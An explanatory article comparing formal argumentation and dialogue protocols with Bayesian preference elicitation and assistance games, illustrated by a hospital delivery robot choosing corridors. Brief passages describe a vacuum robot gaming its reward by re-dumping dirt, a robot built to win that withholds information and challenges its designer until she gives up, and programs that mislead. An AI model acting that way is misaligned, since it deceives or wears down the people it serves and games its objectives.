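# Formal dialogue protocols compared with Bayesian preference elicitation and assistance games

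## Two ways to settle what an agent should pursue

Formal dialogue protocols and Bayesian preference elicitation are two families of methods that an artificial agent (a program or robot that acts for a person) can use to work out what that person wants it to do. In a dialogue protocol, the person and the agent exchange claims and reasons under fixed rules, and a public record tracks what each has committed to. In Bayesian preference elicitation, the agent is uncertain about what the person wants, so it assigns a probability to each possibility and revises the probabilities as the person answers questions or acts. In assistance games, a newer branch of the Bayesian family, the person and the agent share one payoff, but only the person knows what it is. Dialogue protocols come from philosophical logic and argumentation theory, while the Bayesian methods come from decision theory and operations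 research.

Both families address the problem that a designer's instructions about what an agent should pursue can turn out to be incomplete or wrong. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a machine a task and cannot easily interfere with it afterwards should first make sure that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes him and adds a textbook example. If a designer wants a clean floor but rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt, the robot earns the most reward by endlessly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

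An agent cannot simply wait for a perfect instruction, because inaction also has consequences, usually bad ones, as when a delivery robot stands still in a corridor. It therefore has to act on an instruction that it cannot fully trust. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) take up the view that the reward a person writes down is only a source of information about the reward the person intends. An agent can challenge that information through argument or use it in a calculation.

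### Dialogue as a game with rules

Logicians studied rule-bound disputes in the Middle Ages, but *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) dates the modern study to Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher who published the book *Fallacies* in 1970 and a paper on formal dialogue a year later. Hamblin noticed that formal logic cannot fault an argument that begs the question by assuming the point in dispute, because if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. According to notes on the book from McMaster University, he proposed extending logic to the conversation around the argument and treating the fallacy as a breach of the conversation's rules.

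Mackenzie, who joined Hamblin's seminar in 1968, describes the method in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011). Rules define which of all possible dialogues are legal. At each point in a legal dialogue, they determine which utterances would keep it legal. For instance, if one speaker says "Is it the case that p?", the other must speak next and say "p", "It is not the case that p" or "I'm not sure that p".

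A dialogue protocol is a set of rules that fixes which moves each party may make at each point and when the dialogue ends. A move is one utterance of a permitted type. The common types are claim, why (a demand for reasons), since (the reasons), concede and retract. Each participant also has a commitment store, a public record of the statements they currently stand by, whatever they privately believe. In Prakken's example, a defendant who knows he is guilty may still defend his innocence in court, and his store then holds the opposite of what he believes. Both sides can read a store and hold each other to it, which they cannot do with private beliefs. This is an advantage, even though the possible mismatch with belief looks like a serious defect in a method meant to find out what somebody wants.

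Which rules make sense depends on what the dialogue is for. The usual classification comes from the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, who in 1995 distinguished six types. Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*, lay them out by starting situation, common goal and individual aims:

| Type | Starting situation | Goal of the dialogue | What each participant is after |
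|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by verbal means | Persuade the other |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the best of it |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Knowledge and agreement | Find a proof or destroy one |
| Information-seeking | One party does not know | Spread knowledge, reveal positions | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |
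| Deliberation | Something has to be done | Reach a decision | Influence the outcome |
| Eristic (a quarrel) | Conflict and antagonism | An accommodation in the relationship | Hit the other party and win in the onlookers' eyes |

Walton calls these types normative models, which real conversations need not match exactly. Most conversations mix them. McBurney and Parsons, in *Dialogue Games in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a purchase that begins with the buyer asking for information, moves to persuasion about some feature of the product, and ends in bargaining. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) adds five later types, including the command dialogue, in which one party tells the other what to do. For an agent that serves a person, persuasion and deliberation matter most, and persuasion often arises during deliberation. Prakken points out that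 people who are deciding what to do may find that they disagree about a plan's effects.

Greenwood and her colleagues also sharpen the classification by considering two parties' views on a single proposition. Each party may accept it, reject it or have no view, which gives nine combinations. If one accepts it and the other rejects it, they disagree, and persuasion is the fitting dialogue. If only one has a view, the other can ask about it. If neither has a view, they need an inquiry, or a deliberation if the topic is an action.

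A protocol settles who may say what, but not which arguments prevail. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, supplied a way to decide that. One argument attacks another by contradicting its conclusion, its premises or the inference between them. Dung ignores the arguments' content and represents them as points, with attacks as arrows between them. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments if members of the set attack all of that argument's attackers.

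His example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says the second's government is blocking negotiations by not recognising the first's government (argument A). The second replies that neither government recognises the other (B). The first answers that the second's government is a terrorist government, which is meant to justify not recognising it (C). A and B attack each other, C attacks B, and nothing attacks C.

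The grounded rule, the most cautious of those that Dung defines, starts with an empty set. It accepts every argument that has no attackers, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeats until nothing changes. Here the first round accepts C. The second adds A, because C attacks A's only attacker, B. B is not accepted, and the first speaker wins.

This result depends entirely on what the two speakers happened to say. Suppose the second speaker had rebutted the charge of terrorism and the first had not answered. The grounded rule would accept the rebuttal and reject C. A and B would still attack each other, and with no other argument to defend either one, the rule would accept neither. The same thing happens in Dung's other example, where one argument concludes that Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and the other that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker.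 The grounded set is empty. That accurately reflects the arguments, but it doesn't help an agent that must act decide what to do.

McBurney and Parsons note that dialogue games, unlike the games of economic theory, leave out payoffs for winning and losing and probabilities for the moves an opponent might make.

### Wishes as an unknown quantity

The Bayesian tradition is built out of payoffs and probabilities. It represents what the person wants by a reward parameter, θ, which the person knows and the agent does not. The agent starts with a prior, a probability P(θ) for each possible value. It also needs a human model, an assumption about how likely a person with a given θ is to say or do each thing. When the person then says or does c, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

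P(θ | c) = P(c | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(c | θ′) · P(θ′)

The sum is over all the values θ′ that the agent considers possible. The likelihood, P(c | θ), comes from the human model. The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to the values of θ. To find an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies the action's value under each θ by the current probability of that θ and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

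Everything that the agent learns passes through the likelihood. The standard choice for it is the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann-rational model:

P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′, θ))

Here r(c, θ) is the reward of option c for a person with parameter θ, the sum runs over the options c′ that were open to that person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better ones. At β = 0 all options are equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best option, and in the limit whatever the person picked must be at least as good as every alternative. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the model that adds the fewest assumptions about a person whose choices fall, on average, a fixed amount short of the best. They also apply it to behaviour that does not look like an answer. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let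 it run, so switching it off is a choice that carries information about θ.

The model is still the default account of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of outputs, and engineers usually keep β fixed (*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, 2026). In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) gives axioms that only this formula satisfies. The central axiom requires that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in their value, regardless of what else is available. This is reasonable when the options are distinct, but it fails when some are near-copies of each other. Pitis offers the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, so they give little support for using the formula to describe how people choose.

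Another weakness is that β measures how closely choices follow the modelled values but not why they depart from them, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A careful person whose values the model gets wrong can have the same β as a careless person.

### A robot with two corridors

In a hypothetical example, a hospital delivery robot can take the fast ward corridor (F) or the quiet outer corridor (Q). It does not know whether its designer cares most about speed (θ1) or the patients' sleep (θ2).

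| Route | Value if speed matters most (θ1, probability 0.6) | Value if sleep matters most (θ2, probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, ward corridor | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Q, outer corridor | 6 | 8 | 6.8 |

With no further information, the robot takes Q, although the designer more probably cares about speed, because it loses 4 if it takes Q when she wanted speed and 8 if it takes F when she wanted quiet. F is the better choice only when the probability of θ1 exceeds two thirds.

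Now suppose the robot sees the designer carry a parcel herself along the outer corridor. With β at 0.5, the noisily rational model gives a designer who cares most about speed a 12% chance of taking this route, and one who cares most about sleep a 98% chance. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of θ2 from 0.40 to about 0.85. With β at 0.1, the two chances are 40% and 69%, and the same observation raises the probability of θ2 only to about 0.53. With β at 0, the robot learns nothing. Near-copies cause trouble here too. If the outer corridor has two doors and the robot's model lists them separately, the 12% chance rises to 21%, though nothing about the designer or the building has changed.

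In a dialogue protocol, the robot would start from its designer's claim that F is the right route, rather than from a prior of 0.6, and it would be allowed to ask her why.

A single choice of route is the simplest case. For problems with many steps, the usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought from operations research into AI. A POMDP consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and a set of observations with their probabilities. The agent never sees the state, so it keeps a belief over the possible states and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. In the paper's example, a robot stands in a row of four cells and can perceive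 only whether it is in the third, the goal. It is equally likely to start in any of the other three, and each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. After two moves east without seeing the goal, the robot assigns a probability of 0.736 to being in the last cell. The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to what the robot should do next, so it doesn't need to remember the history itself. The hidden part of the state can also be a person's wishes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the assistance game to a POMDP whose hidden state includes θ.

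In this framework, Kaelbling and her colleagues do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. For an agent that serves a person, asking a question is therefore one more action, which takes time but may be worth it. The agent can also gather information without words. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review, describes robots that slightly turn an object they are carrying with somebody, to draw out a response that shows where the person means to go. Working systems approximate because exact solutions require too much computation. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) note in *Belief-State Engine* that finding an exact solution is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is finite, which in practice rules it out for large problems, and that no algorithm can solve the general case when the number of steps is unlimited.

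### Three questions for either method

A dialogue protocol can guarantee properties of the exchange, for example that it will end or that nobody can be forced into a contradiction. A Bayesian approach can guarantee the best decision on average, provided that the agent's prior and its human model are right. The hospital robot's designer might reasonably want both guarantees, but they are hard to trade off because they concern different things.

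The dialogue method assumes that the designer can state her reasons and defend them when the robot asks. The Bayesian calculation does not require her to explain anything, but it assumes that her choices follow her wishes in roughly the way the formula describes.

Parties can disagree even when each knows what the other wants. Suppose the designer wants speed and the night nurse wants quiet, and both know this. Asking them more questions will not remove the conflict. Greenwood and colleagues separate two kinds of disagreement that can look alike from outside. The designer and the nurse may dispute a fact, such as whether the robot wakes anyone, which a noise meter in the ward could settle. Or they may agree on every fact but rank speed and sleep differently, in which case the meter would not resolve the dispute.

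## Persuasion protocols with commitment stores

Suppose the hospital robot's designer tells it to take the ward corridor at night, and the robot has information that counts against this. A persuasion dialogue starts from this kind of conflict of opinion. Researchers have written many protocols for such dialogues, often with different names for the same moves. Prakken's 2006 review describes them all within a single specification, so readers can see which parts differ and what follows from each difference.

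### The parts of a dialogue system

A persuasion system has a topic, t, and participants with roles. The proponent holds a positive view of t, and the opponent doubts it but doesn't have to believe the opposite.

The participants use two languages. The topic language contains the statements they argue about, such as "the ward corridor is faster", and the negation of each. The communication language contains the moves they make with those statements. A logic determines which reasons support which conclusions. Some systems also have a context, a fixed and consistent body of knowledge that nobody may dispute. In a court case the context is the relevant law, and for the robot it could be the floor plan.

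The rest of the system consists of rules:

- The protocol is a function that takes the context and the dialogue so far and returns the set of moves allowed next. When that set is empty, the dialogue has ended.
- The effect rules determine how a move changes the commitment stores. A new store depends only on the move and on the store just before it.
- The outcome rules determine who has won and who has lost.

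Prakken treats strategy as a property of the participants, so the dialogue system does not include advice on how to argue well, just as the rules of chess do not include good openings.

Most systems share the same effect rules for the five common moves. If C is the speaker's store before the move, the store afterwards is:

- **claim φ**: C ∪ {φ}
- **why φ**: C, unchanged
- **concede φ**: C ∪ {φ}
- **retract φ**: C − {φ}
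- **φ since S**: at least C ∪ S, where S is the set of premises. Some systems add φ too, because a speaker can use this move to attack as well as to answer a "why".

None of these rules refers to belief, so a store need not match what its owner privately thinks. If the legal moves also never depend on private beliefs, Prakken says the protocol has a public semantics. A night nurse who read the transcript could then check whether each move by the designer and the robot was legal.

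Systems differ in how easily a participant acquires commitments. In Mackenzie's 1979 system, silence implies consent, so a claim enters the hearer's store as well as the speaker's and stays there until the hearer challenges it. A robot under this rule would be committed to every claim its designer made unless the robot objected. In 1995, Walton and Krabbe divided each store into assertions and concessions. A participant must defend an assertion if challenged, but need not defend a concession.

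### A dialogue about the ward corridor

The designer claims that the robot should take the ward corridor at night (*ward*), because it is faster (*faster*). The robot objects that the night log records patients waking up as it passed (*woken*) and that it has to beep at every ward door (*beeps*). The designer knows that the robot still had its old, louder wheels when the nurses wrote the log (*old wheels*), and she concludes that the log is no longer a reason to avoid the ward (*log outdated*).

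| No. | Speaker | Move | Designer's store | Robot's store | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designer | claim *ward* | ward | (empty) | Designer |
| 2 | Robot | why *ward* | ward | (empty) | Robot |
| 3 | Designer | *ward* since *faster* | ward, faster | (empty) | Designer |
| 4 | Robot | concede *faster* | ward, faster | faster | Designer |
| 5 | Robot | *not ward* since *woken* | ward, faster | faster, woken, not ward | Robot |
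| 6 | Designer | concede *woken* | ward, faster, woken | faster, woken, not ward | Robot |
| 7 | Designer | *log outdated* since *old wheels* | ward, faster, woken, old wheels, log outdated | faster, woken, not ward | Designer |
| 8 | Robot | *not ward* since *beeps* | ward, faster, woken, old wheels, log outdated | faster, woken, not ward, beeps | Robot |
| 9 | Designer | concede *beeps* | ward, faster, woken, old wheels, log outdated, beeps | faster, woken, not ward, beeps | Robot |
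| 10 | Designer | retract *ward* | faster, woken, old wheels, log outdated, beeps | faster, woken, not ward, beeps | Robot |

The robot's arguments at moves 5 and 8 are rebutting attacks, because their conclusion contradicts the designer's. Her reply at move 7 is an undercutting attack, because she accepts that the patients woke up but denies that this supports the robot's conclusion now that it has new wheels. She could also have attacked the premise by arguing that the log was wrong.

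Walton and Krabbe's system cannot accommodate this dialogue, because it uses a deductive logic and does not allow counterarguments. Anyone who gives a reason also becomes committed to the unstated premise that the reason implies the conclusion. After move 3, the robot would therefore have to concede or challenge "if the ward corridor is faster, the robot should take it". If it conceded both this and *faster*, it would have to concede *ward*. Prakken ran into this problem when he tried to fit his own example, a dispute about whether a car with an airbag is safe, into their rules.

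The last column of the table follows a scheme from *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) that determines who is winning after every move. Each move after the opening claim either attacks or surrenders to one earlier move by the other side. A move is "in" if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out". Otherwise it is out. A move that nobody has attacked is therefore in. Conceding one premise of an argument does not count as surrendering to the whole argument. The proponent is winning as long as the opening claim is in.

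After move 5, for example, nobody has attacked the robot's argument about the log, so that move is in and move 3 is out. The robot's question at move 2 then has no successful answer, so it is in and the opening claim is out. Move 7 puts move 5 out, which reverses the status of all these earlier moves. At move 8 the robot goes back to move 3 and attacks it with a new argument instead of defending the one about the log. This is enough to put the robot ahead again.

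Under the older rule in the philosophical literature, a dialogue ends only when the opponent concedes the main claim or the proponent retracts it. A stubborn participant can therefore avoid losing by never giving in. If the protocol keeps a running score, the designer is already behind after move 8, whether or not she admits it.

Prakken also uses the score to keep a dialogue focused. In his strictest protocol, an attack is legal only if it changes the status of the opening claim, and the turn passes as soon as the speaker is ahead. A concession or retraction is legal only where an attack in its place would have changed that status. All ten moves in the table satisfy these rules. After the tenth, the designer has no legal move left, because she has surrendered to the question at move 2 and no move elsewhere can restore her claim. Because the test covers only the structure of the dialogue,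 an argument could pass even if its premise is irrelevant to its conclusion. Prakken gives the example of arguing that somebody owes you 50,000 dollars because the earth is round.

### Termination and the link between winning and acceptability

A persuasion dialogue may never end, because one party can ask why the other claims p, then why it claims the reason q, and so on without limit. According to Prakken's review, termination is generally provable only if participants must take their premises from the context or from their own stock of beliefs. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, prove termination for two programs with finite sets of beliefs. In their persuasion protocol, a dialogue ends as soon as a participant repeats itself, and the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the size of the larger set of beliefs.

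Prakken doubts that results of this kind have much practical value. Real participants learn from each other and look things up, so they rarely run out of arguments, and anyone who wants to obstruct the dialogue can always challenge another premise. An undisputed context limits such challenges, as does a referee who can require the challenger to argue against a premise instead of questioning it. Walton and Krabbe fix the number of turns in advance.

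A more informative guarantee connects the score with Dung's grounded rule, which addresses the worry that the winner is just the better talker. Prakken proves that, under certain conditions, the proponent is ahead exactly when the dialogue contains an argument for the claim that is acceptable given the premises of all arguments that are still defended. An argument is no longer defended if one of its premises faces an unanswered "why", or if its speaker has retracted part of it in reply to a challenge.

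The theorem covers only finite dialogues in which nobody surrenders, because a participant can lose by conceding something unnecessarily. It therefore does not apply to the designer's dialogue as it stands, which contains concessions and a retraction. Without them, moves 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 remain. Suppose the logic ranks both arguments about noise above the argument about speed. Nothing attacks the argument about beeping, so the grounded rule accepts it, and it defeats the only argument for *ward*. The robot is also ahead on the score, as the theorem requires.

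The theorem's most demanding condition is that the participants have stated every counterargument that anyone could build from the premises already put forward. Suppose the designer's reason at move 3 had been that the ward corridor is faster as long as its doors are open. When the robot brings up the log, she replies that the ward doors are shut at night, so the patients cannot have heard the robot. Her two statements undermine her own argument, because the ward corridor loses its advantage when the doors are shut. If the robot fails to combine them, she stays ahead even though her own statements no longer support her claim.

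Extra rules can weaken the guarantees in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, Prakken shows that requiring every speaker's store to remain consistent, which seems reasonable, can leave a proponent unable to win even though the defended arguments support her claim. The reply that would win can contradict something she said earlier, in a line of argument she has since abandoned. She cannot always retract that statement, because the strict rules require a retraction to be relevant.

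Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem is about what follows from the premises, which may be false. If a software change had stopped the robot from beeping at doors, the designer would still have lost after conceding that it beeped. The theorem does not require sincerity either. She might have retracted *ward* because she was late for a meeting, and her store would look the same as if the robot had persuaded her.

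### Attitudes to asserting and accepting

A protocol can try to secure some sincerity by making the legal moves depend on what each participant believes. Parsons and colleagues do this for dialogues between programs. Each program has a set of beliefs that may contradict each other, ranked by how firmly it holds them. An argument for p is a consistent set of beliefs that entails p and contains nothing superfluous, and it is only as strong as its weakest member. In building arguments, a program can also use whatever is in the other's commitment store. How demanding it is about arguments is its attitude, which it has to observe throughout the dialogue:

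| What the program needs before it may assert or accept p | Attitude to asserting | Attitude to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Some argument for p | Confident | Credulous |
| An argument for p, and no stronger one for not-p | Careful | Cautious |
| An acceptable argument for p | Thoughtful | Skeptical |

A careful program (middle row) checks only for stronger arguments that p is false. A thoughtful program (bottom row) also considers attacks on the premises, but it isn't always stricter. It may assert p despite a stronger argument for not-p if it has a still stronger argument against that argument.

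In the persuasion protocol, one program asserts p. The other accepts p if its attitude allows. If not, it asserts not-p if it can, and otherwise challenges p. The first program must answer a challenge by stating its premises for p, and the other then treats each premise in the same way. The protocol has no retraction move.

The attitudes largely determine who can convince whom. A credulous program accepts whatever the other asserts, even if it believes the opposite, because the other can always offer some argument. Two programs that are careful in asserting and cautious in accepting do better, because one can convince the other of p only if it believes p more strongly than either believes not-p. If both are thoughtful and skeptical, persuasion succeeds only if both have an acceptable argument for p after the dialogue.

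Mixed attitudes allow a program to mislead, which Parsons and colleagues define as convincing the other program of something the first would not accept. A program that is confident in asserting but cautious in accepting can do this, because it may assert p based on a weak argument while holding a stronger one against it. Parsons and colleagues note that even well-matched attitudes do not stop programs from being mistaken, or from lying if they have a strong enough reason.

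These results are of limited help with the robot's designer, because no protocol can make her thoughtful and skeptical, though the robot's makers could program the robot to be. The rules also refer to private beliefs, so the protocol no longer has a public semantics, and the night nurse could not tell from the transcript whether either party had followed it.

It is also hard for the participants themselves to check whether they may make a move. With beliefs in ordinary propositional logic, deciding whether a conclusion follows from them is co-NP-complete, so all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. A confident program has to find a consistent set of beliefs that entails the conclusion. This is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it probably can't be done in polynomial time even by a computer that can solve any NP problem in one step. Finding an attack on one of an argument's premises is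 equally hard. Showing that no such attack exists is complete for the complementary class, Π₂ᵖ, and a thoughtful or skeptical program may have to do this for several arguments before it can make a move. Parsons and colleagues conclude that a direct implementation would be intractable. They suggest simpler languages, such as rules of the form "if a and b, then c", which allow polynomial-time proofs but are less expressive.

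Prakken found a different weakness when he ran small examples through the protocol. In hospital terms, suppose a program plays the designer's part and firmly believes that the outer corridor is flooded, and that the robot should take the ward corridor if it is. The robot believes *not ward*, but less firmly. The program asserts *ward*, a cautious robot replies with *not ward*, and the program has to ask why. The robot may offer the belief itself as its reason. Any further challenge would be a repetition, so the dialogue ends quickly, as the theorem guarantees, but without agreement. Their combined beliefs supported *ward*, but neither of them had mentioned the flood, which was the deciding fact.

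### Playing to win against one's own designer

Persuasion between two parties is a zero-sum game because at most one side gives up. The proponent can win only if she is still committed to the claim at the end, and the opponent only if he is not committed to it. Prakken suggests that being zero-sum may be the main difference between persuasion and information-seeking, inquiry and deliberation dialogues.

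The designer and her robot do not have opposed interests in this way. If the beeping would have woken the ward, losing the argument was good for her. But a robot built to win would have reason to withhold anything that favoured the ward corridor and to challenge every premise until she gave up. Prakken expects self-interested programs to search every possibility for a way to avoid losing. Human participants can usually rely on conventions such as not challenging too much, but a protocol designer may have to write these into the rules when the participants are programs.

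Who speaks first also matters, because in the protocol of Parsons and colleagues the party that opens has the burden of proof. If the two sides' arguments are equally strong, the opener fails to persuade the other side. A designer who opens with an instruction would therefore lose every tie against her robot, but she would win ties if the robot had to open with its objection.

One way to soften the contest is to let a third party decide the outcome, as when a court convicts a suspect who maintains his innocence to the end. Prakken calls this conflict resolution and distinguishes it from pure persuasion, in which the result depends only on the parties' own commitments. The Pleadings Game, which Thomas Gordon designed in the 1990s as a model of civil pleading, may suit a designer better because it produces a list of the claims on which the parties still disagree. If any remain, there is no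 winner and the court decides. A robot could give its designer such a list and leave the decision to her.

The ten moves about the ward corridor did not produce a decision either. The designer is no longer committed to *ward*, but she has not accepted *not ward*, and neither she nor the robot has proposed the outer corridor. To choose a route, they would have to move from persuasion to deliberation.

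## Deliberation protocols and arguments from values

The designer and her robot need a different kind of protocol to deliberate about a route. *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue* (McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, 2007) presents the first formal framework for deliberation dialogues. Most of it appears in an earlier version, *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001).

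Unlike the proponent in a persuasion dialogue, participants in a deliberation don't start out committed to one of the options. They also share what they know and want, whereas a negotiator may do better to hide it. Sharing matters because the best option for a group can look poor to each member until they pool their information. A common rule in agent design lets a program say only what it can already support with its own arguments. Hitchcock and colleagues reject this rule because it could keep the best option from being proposed.

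### Eight stages and a goal that can change

Participants in the 2007 protocol exchange six types of sentence:

- An action is something that the group might do or recommend, such as taking the outer corridor.
- A goal is a future state of the world that somebody wants, such as every parcel arriving within five minutes.
- A constraint limits the possible actions, as a locked door does.
- A perspective is a criterion for judging actions, such as cost or the patients' sleep.
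- A fact is a possible state of affairs, such as the robot beeping at ward doors.
- An evaluation assesses an action against a goal, a constraint or a perspective.

The protocol has ten moves. "Propose" puts a sentence forward without committing the speaker to it, while "assert" adds it to the speaker's commitment store. "Ask_justify" challenges an assertion, and whoever made the assertion must then retract it or defend it in a persuasion dialogue nested inside the deliberation. "Prefer" ranks one action above another, and can be used only after someone has evaluated both. With "move", a participant asks everyone to say whether they support an action as the group's decision. The other five moves are for opening the dialogue, entering it, rejecting, retracting and withdrawing.

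Suppose the designer, the robot and the night nurse use the protocol to decide how the robot should deliver parcels at night:

| Stage | What the participants do |
|---|---|
| Open | The designer raises the question, and the robot and the nurse enter. |
| Inform | The designer asserts the goal that every parcel should arrive within five minutes. The nurse proposes the patients' sleep as a perspective. |
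| Propose | The designer proposes the ward corridor, and the robot proposes the outer corridor. |
| Consider | The nurse asserts that the ward corridor is bad for sleep. The robot asserts that the outer corridor takes eight minutes and so misses the goal. |
| Revise | The designer retracts her goal and asserts a narrower one, that urgent parcels should arrive within five minutes. The robot proposes the ward corridor for urgent parcels and the outer corridor for the rest. |
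| Recommend | The robot moves the new plan, and the other two assert it. |
| Confirm | All three assert the plan again. |
| Close | The participants withdraw. |

Real deliberations rarely run in such a neat order, and the protocol doesn't require it. Only Open and Close are compulsory. Participants must visit Inform before Propose, and Propose before any of the next four stages. Confirm can only follow Recommend. Otherwise, they can return to any stage except Open as often as they like, but they must close the dialogue after a successful Confirm stage.

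Two stages let participants change a goal. In Inform they discuss which goals are desirable, and anyone can challenge an asserted goal. In Revise they reconsider goals, constraints, perspectives and actions in light of what they have learned about the proposals. The 2001 version also let them revise the question that opened the dialogue. The designer in the example did not know at the start that she wanted speed only for urgent parcels, whereas the Bayesian approach assumes that the person already knows θ.

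Hitchcock and his colleagues took the idea of revision from the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp, who holds that amending the proposal is often a good response to an objection. For example, if critics of a law permitting euthanasia fear that malicious relatives will abuse it, its supporters can amend it to require that the patient be of sound mind and consent in advance.

The 2001 paper assesses the protocol with two short proofs, one that its moves are sufficient to carry out all eight stages and one that programs could hold such dialogues by themselves if they had suitable routines for choosing what to say. A reader's outline of the 2007 paper, *39, The Eightfold Way of Deliberation Dialogue* (2008), lists three headings for the paper's assessment: human dialogues, the deliberation process and deliberation outcomes.

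Neither proof shows that a deliberation will end, or that it will end well. Participants can repeat the stages indefinitely, and because a decision requires unanimity, the nurse could block every plan by staying silent. Hitchcock and his colleagues suggest majority voting as an extension. They also leave to future work cases where participants disagree about how much each perspective matters. The nurse can say that the ward corridor is bad for sleep and the designer can say that it is good for speed, but the protocol has no move for arguing about which should count for more.

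### What a reason for acting contains

To argue about that, the participants need to state which value each proposal serves. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) starts from the practical syllogism, an old pattern of reasoning about action. For example, a traveller has to be in London at 4.15, the 2.30 train will get there by then, so the traveller decides to catch the 2.30. Somebody could accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because there may be another way to get to London, or the trip may rule out something better or have bad side effects.

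Walton's remedy was to treat such an argument as a presumption, which stands until someone asks a critical question its supporter cannot answer. Atkinson and colleagues keep this idea but find his notion of a goal ambiguous. In their example, a man in Liverpool wants to catch a train to London because a friend there is about to leave for Australia. He could say that he wants to be in London by 4.30, that he wants to see his friend, or that friendship requires it. Each reason leaves different alternatives open. If he has to be in London, he could drive there. If he only has to see his friend, he could go to Heathrow Airport instead. If friendship is what matters, a phone call and an apology may be enough.

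They therefore separate the consequences of an action from the goal and the value:

**In circumstances R, perform action A, to reach new circumstances S, which realise goal G and promote value V.**

S includes everything the action brings about, wanted or not. G is the part that somebody wants, and V is the reason for wanting it. The nurse could argue that at night, when patients are asleep (R), the robot should take the outer corridor (A), so that it stays away from the ward (S) and wakes nobody (G), which promotes sleep (V).

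The scheme has sixteen critical questions:

| Subject | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Are they possible? Are they as described? |
| Action | Is it possible? Would it have the stated consequences? |
| Consequences and goal | Are the consequences possible? Is the goal possible? Would the action bring the goal about? |
| Value | Does the goal promote it? Is it a legitimate value? |
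| Alternatives | Is there another way to reach the same consequences? The same goal? The same value? |
| Other effects | Does the action demote the value it is meant to promote? Does it demote another value? Does it promote another value? Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? |

The PARMA protocol (Persuasive Argument for Multiple Agents) turns the scheme into a dialogue game. *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Multi-Agent Argument over Proposals for Action*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, describes how participants can propose, attack and defend an action or a decision not to act. Each critical question becomes an attack. An attacker can deny part of the argument, and can also say what is true instead. For example, the designer might only deny that the patients are asleep, or might add that the ward is empty this week. Atkinson and her colleagues built two versions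 for human users, a Java program and an online discussion forum. Although PARMA deals with proposals for action, it is a persuasion protocol, because one side wants the action and the other argues against it.

The scheme's main advantage is that it shows exactly where people disagree. *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue*, by Walton, Atkinson and colleagues, describes Parmenides, a website that presents a government's case for a policy and asks users about each part of it. In one example, a town proposes a supermarket. A wildlife enthusiast and a corner-shop owner both oppose it, and an ordinary petition would record the same objection from each. On Parmenides, the wildlife enthusiast would deny that the town has wasteland suitable for building, and the shop owner would deny that it lacks shops. The developers tried the system on debates about the Iraq war, fox hunting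 and speed cameras, but had not yet completed field trials.

### Values and audiences

Some disagreements remain after everyone has answered the critical questions. The designer can admit that using the ward corridor is bad for sleep and still want the robot to use it. In 2003, Trevor Bench-Capon extended Dung's account of arguments and attacks to cover such cases. A value-based argumentation framework contains a set of arguments, the attacks between them, a set of values and a function val that assigns each argument the value it promotes. It also contains a set of audiences, each of which is an ordering of the values, such as "speed before sleep".

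For a given audience, argument x defeats argument y if x attacks y and the audience does not rank val(y) above val(x). An attack therefore fails if its target promotes a value that the audience considers more important than the attacker's. After removing the failed attacks, one can apply any of Dung's rules to those that remain. Arguments about facts need separate treatment, because the accuracy of a noise log does not depend on how an audience ranks speed and sleep. The usual solution is to give these arguments the value "truth", which every audience ranks first.

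Four arguments from the designer's dispute with her robot show how this works. The first attacks the second and the third, and they attack it in return. The fourth attacks the third. The last two columns give the results under Dung's grounded rule:

| Argument | Value | Speed before sleep | Sleep before speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the ward corridor, because it is faster. | Speed | Accepted | Rejected |
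| 2. Do not take it, because the robot beeps at every ward door. | Sleep | Rejected | Accepted |
| 3. Do not take it, because the night log records patients waking. | Sleep | Rejected | Rejected |
| 4. The log is out of date, because the robot has new wheels. | Truth | Accepted | Accepted |

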